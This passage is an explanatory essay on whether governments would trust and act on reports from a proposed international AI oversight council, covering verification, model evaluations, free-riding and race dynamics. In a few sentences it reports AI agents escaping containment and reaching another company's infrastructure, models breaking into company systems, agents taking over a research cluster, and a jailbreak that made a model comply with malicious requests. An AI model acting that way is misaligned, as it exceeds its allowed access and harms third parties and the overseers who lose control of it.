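# Would governments accept information from a shared international AI oversight council?

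## What would a shared AI oversight council do?

A shared international AI oversight council would collect information about frontier AI development in several countries, check it, and distribute it to its member governments. No such council exists. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks UN member states only to "explore creating" an international institution that could enable verification. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still urging states to agree on a framework with independent oversight later that autumn. Any account of the council's work therefore has to draw on proposals and on similar bodies in other fields.

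### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of developing them. Governments that want to regulate it need a measurable threshold, and many use training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations a developer's chips perform to produce a model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, defines frontier systems as those that use more training compute than any before them and may also threaten national security. He reports that 10<sup>26</sup> operations had become the usual threshold for extra scrutiny. Compute is a proxy for what a model can do. A rule based on capabilities would be more direct, but developers often discover them only after training or release. Belfield estimates that OpenAI's GPT-2 took 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations to train and its successor GPT-4 took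 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, ten thousand times as many. Because few companies can pay for such increases, he thought international governance could concentrate on five to ten of them.

Verification is the process by which one party gains justified confidence that another is doing what it says or has agreed to do. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls the party being checked the Prover and the party checking it the Verifier. It distinguishes cooperative verification, in which the Prover gives access to its sites or records, from unilateral verification, in which the Verifier works without the Prover's help. Unilateral verification uses what arms controllers call national technical means, a state's own tools for watching others from outside, such as satellites and signal interception.

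The naval agreements of the early twentieth century needed no cooperative verification, because governments thought it infeasible to hide a fleet under construction. AI is harder to monitor from outside. Satellite images can show a data centre and the power lines that feed it, but not what the chips inside are computing. Harack and colleagues doubt that spying or hacking could supply that detail reliably and continuously for all of a rival's data centres.

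Sources and methods are the people, devices and techniques a state uses to obtain intelligence. A state that shows its evidence may expose them and lose the means of getting more. For example, a government that learns someone has tapped its cable will stop using that cable.

The last distinction is between data, which are measurements a monitoring body passes on for governments to interpret, and findings, which are the body's own judgements of what happened or who did it. For example, a month of electricity readings from a data centre is data, while a statement that the operator trained a model there and did not declare it is a finding. When a body issues a finding, it puts its name and reputation behind that judgement.

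### Three flows of information

The first flow of information would run from companies and data centres to the council. Belfield describes four kinds of duty that governments were placing on developers: to notify the government before a frontier training run, to describe their physical and digital security, to report large data centres and large cloud-computing jobs for foreign customers, and to share the results of safety tests. An international body could receive the same information, or audit the national regulators that receive it.

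Access to information requires consent from both the company that owns it and the state where it is held. *AI Verification* (Harack 2026) explains that states fear rivals will find weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, while companies fear losing the insights that give them an edge over competitors. A state can override a company's refusal by law, but the state's own consent is harder to replace and will probably come with conditions. One is managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that let the inspector check one claim without seeing unrelated secrets. Another is a delay between an activity and the check on it. Harack and colleagues expect the inspected side to prefer a longer delay, which can ease its security concerns, while the inspecting side wants a shorter one because a violation can continue in the meantime. They also note that human inspectors pose a difficulty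 because their memories, unlike a computer's, can't be wiped after a test.

Inspectors go where a state has told them there is something to inspect, so the council would also receive information from member states' intelligence services. In the scheme that Harack and colleagues describe, unilateral methods mainly serve to make false or incomplete declarations risky, since a state that leaves a site off its list cannot know whether someone else has already seen it. The service that collected the intelligence has to consent to its reuse. Services usually give this consent item by item and under originator control, the rule that whoever receives intelligence may not pass it on without the agreement of the state that supplied it. The state under observation has no say, although it may well be a fellow member of the council.

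The third flow is from the council back to its members, and permission for the first two flows does not settle what the council may share. A state may let council staff into a data centre on the understanding that its rivals will never read the staff's notes. An intelligence service may show an analyst a satellite image for guidance but forbid any mention of it in a report. Members would also need to agree in advance whether information goes to all of them or only to the states affected, whether they receive raw data or findings, and whether they receive it before or after the inspected state has replied.

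The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has promoted civilian nuclear energy and checked on its military use since 1957, shows one way to arrange this. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a comparison of security agreements, inspectors report their findings to a Board made up of the governments of 35 member states. The Board decides whether a state is failing to comply and can then take the case to the UN Security Council. The agency cannot act directly on its findings. Thirteen of the Board's seats are reserved for states with advanced nuclear technology, and the general membership elects the other 22.

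Because the permissions are separate, a government could grant some and refuse others. It might host inspectors but share no intelligence, or read every report while keeping its own laboratories closed to the council.

### What it could report

Proposals often cover the same few subjects. Each subject has a physical part that instruments or records can establish, and another part that people have to infer.

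| Subject | What instruments or records can show | What people must infer or judge |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | The number and type of chips, where they are, how much power they draw | Which hardware is powerful enough to matter |
| Large training runs | That certain chips ran, when and for how long | Whether work at several sites belonged to one model |
| Tested capabilities | A model's score on a particular test | Whether the score reflects its full ability, and how dangerous that ability is |
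| Safety incidents | What a system reached or damaged, and when | The cause, the seriousness, and what it implies for other systems |
| Undeclared projects | A building, a power supply, a delivery of chips | That the site is an AI project, and that its owner concealed it |

Computing capacity is the closest of these to plain measurement. Chips are physical objects, and most of the best ones come from a very concentrated supply chain. Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of controlled nuclear equipment. Training runs are harder to measure, and how much harder depends on whether developers can spread training across several sites. Belfield's scheme relies on frontier training staying in huge, expensive, visible facilities, and he says the scheme would lose much of its point if developers learned to spread it out. Harack and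 colleagues deliberately assume that developers can do this with little loss of efficiency, so that their proposals hold up in the worse case. If that assumption is right, a report that "a large training run took place" would itself be a conclusion pieced together from evidence at several sites.

A test score is an objective record of how a model performed, but a developer that knows the questions can prepare the model to pass. Harack therefore wants the tests kept secret from the party being tested. Measurement also cannot settle whether a given score makes a model too dangerous to release.

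The facts of an incident and the assessment of it can come from different bodies. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped containment during an evaluation and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Logs can establish that this happened. The UN's scientific panel on AI then judged the escape to be an unusually clear warning of how people might lose control of AI systems, and a government could dispute that assessment while accepting all the logged facts. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports both the escape and the panel's judgment. It also reports a more reassuring case from Australia, where an OpenAI agent accessed nonpublic files on a government health statistics portal but a later government review found that it had touched no sensitive personal data.

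Findings about undeclared projects would be the most valuable to many members, but also the least certain. Finding one hidden site shows that a declaration was false, but no number of clean inspections shows that there are no hidden sites. Harack and colleagues list this asymmetric burden of proof among the basic challenges of AI verification. They also say that a Verifier can check where hardware is or what it did, but not a government's beliefs or intentions, which can't be observed. For example, the council could find that a data centre belongs to the army, but it could only offer an opinion on whether the army means to use it for a first strike.

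### The range of possible bodies

Several quite different institutions could fit this description. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports that a 2023 review by Maas and Villalobos sorted the proposals for international AI bodies into seven models, ranging from building scientific consensus to enforcing restrictions. What each body would tell its members matters most to whether governments would accept the information.

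A scientific panel reviews published evidence and tells members what experts agree on. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed such a panel, a "Commission on Frontier AI", with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as one model. The UN now has a similar body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose first report informed a meeting of all 193 member states in Geneva in mid-2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

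An incident-notification channel alerts members when something has gone wrong, usually based on a report from the party it happened to. Ten AI companies promised early warnings of this sort in the "Paris call for AI safety and security", though neither the United States nor China had signed it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

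In an evaluation network, separate national institutes run comparable tests on particular models and share the results with members. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) takes as its precedent the response teams that multiplied after the Morris worm, a piece of malicious software, disrupted much of the internet in 1988. Those teams began exchanging information through a common forum in 1990.

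An inspectorate modelled on the IAEA uses its own inspections to tell members whether a particular state is keeping its commitments. Belfield's version, an International AI Agency, would monitor compliance with agreed safeguards and, in its last phase, try out audits and inspections of data centres.

The panel needs almost no consent to gather its material, which is already public, and it need not accuse anyone, whereas the inspectorate needs all the consents described above and its most important product is an accusation. The designs can overlap, however. Komaitis prefers the network to a single global institution, arguing that expertise should sit close to where AI is used and that no single actor should control the knowledge needed to govern it. Belfield would build his agency out of such a network of national institutes, adding powers in stages. A fair part of the academic literature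 expects neither a network nor a single institution to win outright. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of that literature, records the view that AI may end up with a "regime complex", meaning several overlapping institutions with no one in charge.

### Four meanings of "accepting" information

If the council reported that a member had trained a large model at an undeclared site, another member's government could accept the report in four senses.

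A government can accept the council's finding of an undeclared training run in four ways. It can receive the finding, have cleared officials read it, and follow the rules for handling it. It can believe it, meaning that its decision-makers come to think the training run probably happened. It can act on it by changing something it would otherwise have left alone, such as an export licence, a defence budget or its own plans for a model. It can also endorse the finding publicly, by stating in its own name that the finding is correct or by voting for a resolution that states this.

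In practice, a government's receiving, believing, endorsing and acting on a finding don't always go together. A government may believe a finding but refuse to endorse it because the accused state is an ally or a large customer. It may also endorse a finding it privately doubts because the accusation is useful, or act on one as a precaution without being convinced. Some governments may not even see the findings, since a state can stay outside the council, or join and not read the reports.

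They also leave different evidence. Membership lists and attendance records show which governments receive information, while votes and speeches show which ones endorse it. Some of the actions governments take are visible, but it is seldom clear what caused them, because a government that tightens its export controls after a report may have been planning to do so anyway. Belief is the hardest to observe and often becomes known only when archives open, so a vote against a finding is poor evidence that the government thought it was false.

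A government can act or give its endorsement without being fully convinced. In 1988 the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, defended the treaty on intermediate-range missiles by conceding that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", but said that its provisions did the job. Harack and colleagues, who cite his testimony, raise the same problem for AI. They ask how much the other side should worry about the remaining 20% if a foolproof system covers 80% of a state's computing hardware. They answer that it depends on why the parties wanted the agreement. Two governments could therefore fully believe the same report and still respond in opposite ways.

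## What would a government learn from it that it could not find out alone?

Governments already know a good deal about foreign frontier AI, so the council's information would be useful only for what it added. It would add a lot to what some governments know and quite little to what others know.

### What governments can already see

Released models are the easiest to study. Most leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models (the numbers a model learns in training), so a foreign government can run and test those models on its own machines without asking permission.

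In the United States, a small office in the Commerce Department does this work. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American models on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When the testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

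CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 used a more elaborate method. CAISI says its staff committed in advance to nine benchmarks in five fields, including two non-public benchmarks. They ran the model with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to rule out mistakes in their own set-up. They then combined the scores using a technique from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and models the chance that the model solves the task as σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 as θ − δ increases. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Fitting this formula to all the results gives one ability estimate per model, and the lag is the time since American models first reached the same ability. V4 came out level with OpenAI's GPT-5, released about eight months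 earlier.

DeepSeek's own figures had made V4 look as good as American models released two months earlier. V4 was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on mathematics, solving 97% of one set of competition problems while GPT-5.5 solved them all. But on PortBench, a private test of translating software from one programming language to another, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. If CAISI is right, a government that relied on DeepSeek's figures would have underestimated V4's lag by six months.

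Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured something narrower in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which compares only the hacking ability of open-weight models and closed ones, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, graded from beginner to expert, with five attempts at each. It also tested them on simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack. One network, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

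GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, on the short tasks and Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on the network. AISI therefore estimated open models' lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it tested only a few networks. It also says that it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them, and that the results don't show how large the lag is for abilities other than hacking.

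In the same month, the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) published the results a week after the model came out. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones", compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tasks that involved attacking the software behind Google's Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the best American models did so in about 20. The institutes called this a preliminary assessment, and K3's overall cyber score rests on a single benchmark. Even so, two governments with good testers found out roughly how dangerous a new foreign model was in one field within a week of its release.

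Estimates from outside government of China's lag behind the US in AI differ a good deal. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* cites an October 2026 calculation by Bloomberg Intelligence that the top Chinese models trailed by only 3%. The figure comes from LiveBench, a public leaderboard on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the lag at up to nine months and cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of six to seven months for one pair of models. Part of the disagreement comes from using different measures, since nobody can convert 2.3 points on a leaderboard into months without knowing how fast scores rise. A minister who read both articles could conclude either that the American lead had nearly gone or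 that it was growing.

Besides watching data centres by satellite, governments can use trade records to see who bought which chips. The United States is best placed to track these sales because the leading chip designer, Nvidia, is American. *China’s AI runs on American chips*, a commentary from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that also covers AI policy, puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's.

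Such counts are incomplete. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese developers rented chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia until the Commerce Department tightened its rules on that trade. DeepSeek is also moving to chips made by the Chinese company Huawei, and these do not appear in American export records.

Developers and regulators publish a fair amount themselves. DeepSeek issues technical reports on its models, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Chinese rules on labelling AI-generated content and on companion chatbots in enough detail to recommend that Americans learn from parts of them. Governments presumably also learn from espionage, though outsiders can't tell how much. After the American elections of November 2026, 80,000 Hours called it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government was stealing model weights from American companies, which would give it fuller access to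 those models than the US government has. This is a suspicion rather than a documented case, but it suggests how uneven governments' private knowledge may be.

### What stays hidden

All these lag estimates compare released models. Developers also have unreleased ones, which a foreign government cannot test unless it steals them or the developer agrees. Several American companies have agreed to let the US government test theirs. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models, and developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese models all cover released ones. Suppose the measured lag is eight months, and developers in one of the two countries are holding back models six months better than their public ones. The true lag would be two months if those developers were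 Chinese and fourteen if they were American.

Algorithmic advances are even harder to detect, because a better way of training a model leaves nothing for a satellite or customs officer to record. 80,000 Hours estimates that Chinese models are about six and a half months behind, despite the sixteenfold difference in computing power. Better algorithms might partly explain why the lag isn't longer, but so might rented chips, stolen weights or distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). Tom's Hardware reports that many people believe distillation explains much of China's progress, which several Chinese laboratories deny.

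A government would plan differently depending on whether a rival's progress came from distillation or from better algorithms, since American companies can make distillation harder but cannot stop a rival from using a good algorithm it already has. The council might not be able to find this out either, since managed access would probably keep inspectors from seeing training methods.

The remaining gap is incidents that stay inside an AI company. The best-known incidents of 2026 affected somebody outside the company. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's infrastructure, and Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three companies during security tests. But if an AI system deceives its developers in a laboratory and is then shut down, there is no outside victim to complain. 80,000 Hours includes a case of this kind in its questions for Congress, saying that the public still lacked the full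 story of how a swarm of AI agents took over an OpenAI research cluster. A foreign government would want that story because its own country's developers may be about to make the same mistake.

### What governments do not know about their own companies

A government may not hear about such incidents at home either. According to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, as of September 2026 no US federal statute generally required AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour or alarming new capabilities that had not yet caused concrete harm. Some narrower duties did exist. A listed company had to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors, and every state required notice to people whose personal data had leaked. But a developer could keep an alarming test result private if it involved no breach, injured no customers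 and did not affect investors.

Some US states go further. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, California's SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", including theft of model weights and loss-of-control events, and New York's RAISE Act requires notification within about 72 hours. But a duty to tell a state agency does not get the information to the federal officials who deal with other countries.

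Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (2026), see a version of the problem in both the United States and China. They report that the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act had stalled in Congress, and that the voluntary accord leading companies signed at the White House that September did not require them to notify regulators. China's government has ample power over its companies, but it divides oversight among the Cyberspace Administration, the industry and science ministries, the economic planning commission and other agencies. In the version published in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, they add that some of these agencies lack technical capacity. Many of the best Chinese experts work in private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models or read its internal logs.

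The American testing office, CAISI, has expertise but little standing. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026) notes that nobody in the federal government or the companies has a legal duty to listen to it, and puts its funding for the year at about $15 million, including half of a two-year loan. AISI had almost six times as much. Transformer also reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. The Kimi K3 results still appeared in July, so the halt was not complete at first. By November, however, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that the office had stopped publishing research and had no permanent head. Officials there had recently been asked to report informally to the White House, and critics feared that findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry.

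A government cannot pass on incident reports that it never receives, so a council that depended on governments for its information would miss those incidents too. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* makes the same point about talks between Washington and Beijing, saying that leaders' support without capable agencies at home "produces a channel rather than a process". But a council with its own inspectors might tell a government things it did not know about its domestic industry. Such a council would also be harder for one government to silence. Any foreign ministry that relied on CAISI's public reports lost them because of a decision made in Washington.

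### An illustrative calculation

Information has value to a government when it changes what the government does. In an illustrative example with invented numbers, two rival governments have agreed to pause frontier development. One, government A, puts the probability that its rival will cheat at 0.3. If A races ahead, it loses 10 whatever the rival does. If A pauses, it loses nothing if the rival complies and 40 if the rival cheats and pulls ahead.

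Without further information, A's expected loss is 0.3 × 40 = 12 if it pauses and 10 if it races, so it races. Pausing would be the better choice only if A put the probability of cheating below 10/40, or 0.25.

Now suppose a council raises an alarm in 80% of cases where the rival cheats and in 10% of cases where the rival complies.

- The probability of an alarm is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. After an alarm the chance that the rival is cheating is 0.24/0.31, or about 0.77, so A races. This adds 0.31 × 10 = 3.1 to the expected cost.
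- If the council is silent, the chance of cheating falls to 0.06/0.69, or about 0.09, so A pauses. The rival cheats undetected with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, which adds 0.06 × 40 = 2.4.

The total is 5.5. Without the council A's cost was 10, so the council's information is worth 4.5 to it.

Government B faces the same rival but has good intelligence services, which detect cheating 60% of the time and raise false alarms 10% of the time. Without a council, B races after an alarm, for an expected loss of (0.18 + 0.07) × 10 = 2.5, and pauses otherwise, for an expected loss of 0.12 × 40 = 4.8. Its total expected loss is 7.3. If B joins the council, and the council's errors are independent of those of B's own services, four situations can arise.

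| B's services | Council | Probability, rival cheating | Probability, rival complying | B's better choice | Added to expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Alarm | 0.144 | 0.007 | Race | 1.51 |
| Alarm | Silent | 0.036 | 0.063 | Race | 0.99 |
| Silent | Alarm | 0.096 | 0.063 | Race | 1.59 |
| Silent | Silent | 0.024 | 0.567 | Pause | 0.96 |

The last column adds up to 5.05, so the council saves B 7.3 − 5.05 = 2.25, half of what it saved A. If B's services were as good as the council, at 80% detection, the saving would shrink to 0.81. The calculation also makes the generous assumption that the council's errors are independent of those made by B's services. A council that worked from the same satellite images as B's services, or from tips those services had supplied, would often miss the same things. In the extreme case where the council caught everything B's services caught and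 made the same false alarms, B would gain 1.8.

Distrust also reduces the value of the information. Suppose A, which has no services of its own, thinks there is an even chance that the council is useless and always silent, perhaps because the rival has captured it. An alarm still proves that the council works, but it now comes with probability 0.5 × 0.31 = 0.155 and adds 1.55 to A's expected loss. The probability of silence is 0.845, and the probability that the rival cheats and the council is silent is 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.18. The chance of cheating after silence is therefore about 0.21, still just under the 0.25 above which A would race, so A pauses, which adds 0.18 × 40 = 7.2. The total expected loss is 8.75, and the gain from the information has fallen from 4.5 to 1.25. Once A thinks the council is more than about 69% likely to be useless, it races whatever the council reports,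 so the information is worth nothing to it.

A government that considers only information will join if its gain exceeds the harm it expects from letting the council see its own industry. If that expected harm is 3 for every government, the trusting government without services joins, because its gain is 4.5. The government with good services and the one that doubts the council both stay out.

The United States and China have the most frontier AI to inspect, but they also have strong intelligence services, so they would gain less from the council than middle powers, which have less to inspect. If information were the only reason to join, the council could end up with many members that want its reports but few sites to visit.

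Higher stakes may partly make up for this. If every loss in the example were ten times as large for B, the superpower, B would gain 22.5, compared with A's 4.5. A superpower could then have good reason to join even though the council told it little that was new, provided the harm from exposure had not grown just as fast. The example also assumes that the rival has a fixed 0.3 chance of cheating, but a rival that expects inspection may behave differently.

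### Reading the reports without joining

Publishing the council's findings weakens the reason to join, because government A can then read them without admitting inspectors. It keeps the full 4.5 if it stays outside, but only 4.5 − 3 = 1.5 if it joins. This is free-riding, the use of a shared good by someone who does not contribute to it. If every government reasoned this way, the council would have nobody to inspect and nothing to publish. AISI's estimates of the open-weight lag are already a shared good, since any government can read them for free, but Britain can produce them without any other country's consent.

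Some states would be more tempted to free-ride than others. The United States and China could not free-ride on each other for long, because neither would be likely to keep admitting inspectors while the other stayed out. A state with no frontier developers has little to expose, so as a member it would mainly have to contribute money and staff. Free-riding should tempt the states in between, which have a modest AI industry they would prefer not to show and are not important enough for their absence to make the scheme fail.

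The council could reserve some information for members, such as early warnings about incidents, data on particular sites and the details of tests. Warnings are most useful in the first days after an incident and lose much of their value by the time a public report appears. AISI and CAISI did something similar with Kimi K3 when they published scores based partly on private benchmarks.

Reserving information for members has drawbacks. With many members, it will probably leak, and their conduct would reveal some of it anyway. If a dozen governments tightened their chip rules in the same week, an outsider could guess why. Independent experts could not check a members-only report, so a sceptical government would find it harder to trust. A warning about a dangerous model also protects members less if non-members don't get it, because an attacker can work from a country that was not warned.

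### Do states build institutions for information?

Two well-known accounts in international relations hold that they do, at least in part. In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane asked why states cooperate when no authority above them can enforce their agreements. Part of his answer was that international rules and organisations make information about other states easier to get and more reliable. He borrowed an argument from the economics of used cars, in which a buyer who can't tell a sound car from a bad one offers a low price. Owners of sound cars then refuse to sell, and both sides lose a sale that would have suited them. Without a council, Government A is in the buyer's position. It races even though it believes the rival would keep the agreement 70% of the time.

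In *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations*, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal (1998) asked why states set up organisations with staff and buildings when they could just agree on rules. They pointed to centralisation and independence. Centralisation saves effort because one body can collect information that each state would otherwise have to collect for itself. Independence makes the findings more believable because a neutral body has less reason to distort them than a government with a stake in them.

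CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation illustrates the second point. The testers' figures may well be sound, but the announcement quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the report showed clearly that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. If Indonesia or Brazil were choosing between American and Chinese models, its government could reasonably discount a report introduced that way. It would have less reason to discount the same figures from a body that included both the United States and China.

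Both theories apply less well to rivals. Keohane drew his main cases from economic cooperation among rich market economies, most of them allies, which had much to gain from each other's success. Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, objected that a state also worries that its partner will gain more than it does, because the partner may later become an enemy. Better information does not remove that worry and can make it worse. If an accurate report shows that a rival is closer behind than expected, the leading state has a reason to withhold help. An organisation's independence is also fragile because, as Abbott and Snidal accept, powerful states shape organisations to serve their own interests, although they must leave enough independence for weaker states to want to take part.

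The record of 2026 fits the critics' view fairly well. Britain and the United States tested a model together and published the result within a week, but they are close allies that already trusted each other, so this is little evidence that the same arrangement could work where trust is lacking. The United States and China had got no further than an apparent agreement on a channel for reporting incidents, and Lee and Hedlin doubt that either government receives the information it would need to use it. Both theories explain why an institution would be useful, but states often fail to build useful institutions. Even if they all want to know who is cheating, they still have to agree on who will pay for the inspectors and whose laboratories will be inspected first.

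### Chips, models and other reasons to join

Like the IAEA, a council could combine inspection with help towards something its members want besides information. In the example, the government that half distrusts the council gains 1.25 from the council's information and loses 3 from exposure. It would still join if the other benefits of membership were worth more than 1.75.

A council could give governments access to models that they might not get alone. In 2026 the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, Transformer reports, and foreign customers learned that their access depended on Washington. Reliable access would be most valuable to people who defend computer networks. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before attackers have similar ones. It estimated that this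 gap had shrunk to between four and seven months. A member state could use all of that time if it got the closed models on the day of release, whereas a state that had to wait for an open-weight equivalent would have none.

Chips are the other incentive to join. Most middle powers cannot make advanced chips, and China's own supply falls short of what its developers want. According to Tom's Hardware, the developer of the GLM models has reportedly delayed its releases because it has fewer advanced chips to work with. A promise of chips would therefore appeal to many governments, but the countries that control the chips would be giving their rivals the hardware that determines how fast those rivals can advance. And a government that joined for the hardware might still not believe the council's findings.

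The United States has so far kept AI incident alerts separate from chip export controls. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent left export controls out of the offer when he proposed the system to Chinese officials in September 2026.

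## Would knowing more about rivals make governments race less?

In the example, government A raced when it had to guess whether its rival would cheat. With the council's reports, it raced only after an alarm, which was 31% of the time. Advocates of shared oversight generally expect information to calm competition in this way. Research on war and technology races suggests that it sometimes does, but that some accurate information makes a race more dangerous.

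### Why rivals mislead each other

The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, began with the fact that both sides lose something by fighting. Suppose two governments dispute a province, each has an even chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the province's value by fighting. Each expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 of that value from war, so both would do better with any division that gives each of them more than 0.4. Fearon asked why governments sometimes fail to find one.

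One reason governments fight rather than settle is that each has private information about its own strength. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, and so expects fighting to yield 0.6 of what is in dispute after costs, no division can satisfy both, because together they expect more than the whole. They could resolve this by comparing what they know. But a government may win concessions by exaggerating its strength, or keep the advantage of surprise by hiding it. Each side knows the other has these motives, so neither believes what the other announces.

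Fearon gives the example of the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, while Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan could not explain how it planned to win without making the plan less likely to work. A trusted council might have convinced the Russians, but only by revealing the plan, so Japan would probably have kept the council's inspectors out.

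Fearon's other main explanation, the commitment problem, applies even when both sides know everything, so accurate reports about the other side's forces don't remove it. Suppose whoever attacks first wins 70% of the time, and each side loses the equivalent of 15% of what is in dispute by fighting. Each government then expects the equivalent of 55% of it from attacking first, and no division gives both of them that much. Both would prefer an even split to a war in which they attacked at the same moment, but neither can trust the other to stick to the split.

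### The missile gap

The "missile gap" of about 1957 to 1961 shows how one government acted after learning that it had overestimated a rival. In August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and the first two Sputnik satellites soon followed. The CIA (1975) traces the controversy to the American intelligence estimate written in response, which suggested that the Soviet Union might be running a crash programme. By 1960 the American press credited the Soviets with hundreds of working launchers, and John Kennedy was campaigning for president on the issue, according to *Reflections on the Soviet Strategic Missile Threat of 1960*, an American official's recollections.

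On 21 September 1961 the American intelligence agencies cut their estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25. Their paper, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), credits new information, but most of the sources are still censored. John D. Gresham, writing for the Warfare History Network, attributes much of the improvement to the Corona spy satellites, and the CIA also credits secret agents and intercepted communications. The agencies remarked that the Soviet Union had worked hard in its propaganda to create an impression of great missile strength, which is the kind of exaggeration Fearon describes.

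The new evidence did not end the argument in Washington. The Air Force's intelligence chief still believed the Soviets had about 50 launchers and would have 250 by mid-1963, while his colleagues expected 75 to 125 by then. The agencies were also surer than before that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles. Most of these were within reach of Europe, so America's European allies had less reason than Americans to feel relieved.

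American plans barely changed at first. Two days after the estimate, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* proposed expanding the force of ICBMs and submarine-launched Polaris missiles from 122 in 1961 to 1,887 in 1967. He still put Soviet launchers at 25 to 50, so he may not have had time to take in the new figures. But a month later an aide, Major William Smith, was still reviewing the same request for the 1963 budget. His *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Gen. Taylor, October 21* lists 150 Minuteman missiles and six Polaris submarines, as in the draft.

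McNamara based his plan on the targets he expected in 1967, not on matching the Soviet force of 1961. He wanted enough weapons to survive a Soviet attack and then destroy 1,350 to 2,200 targets, including hundreds of missile sites that the Soviets had yet to build. Earlier decisions also limited his choices, accounting for $6.9 billion of the $8.9 billion he needed for 1963.

Good intelligence did help him hold the total down. The Air Force and Navy wanted 3,569 missiles by 1967, and he refused mainly because the extra missiles would destroy few additional targets. He added that if the Soviets built more than expected, the United States would find out in time to respond, so it could keep spare production capacity instead of building the missiles at once. A government that trusted a council's monitoring could make the same choice about AI. But the missile gap suggests that correcting a mistaken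 fear after four years does not undo the programmes the fear helped justify. It can't show whether accurate information in 1957 would have prevented them.

### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

Fearon was writing about war. An AI race carries the further danger that a developer in a hurry causes a disaster. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, modelled this with a few quantities:

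- Each team has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum *μ*. All values in that range are equally likely.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
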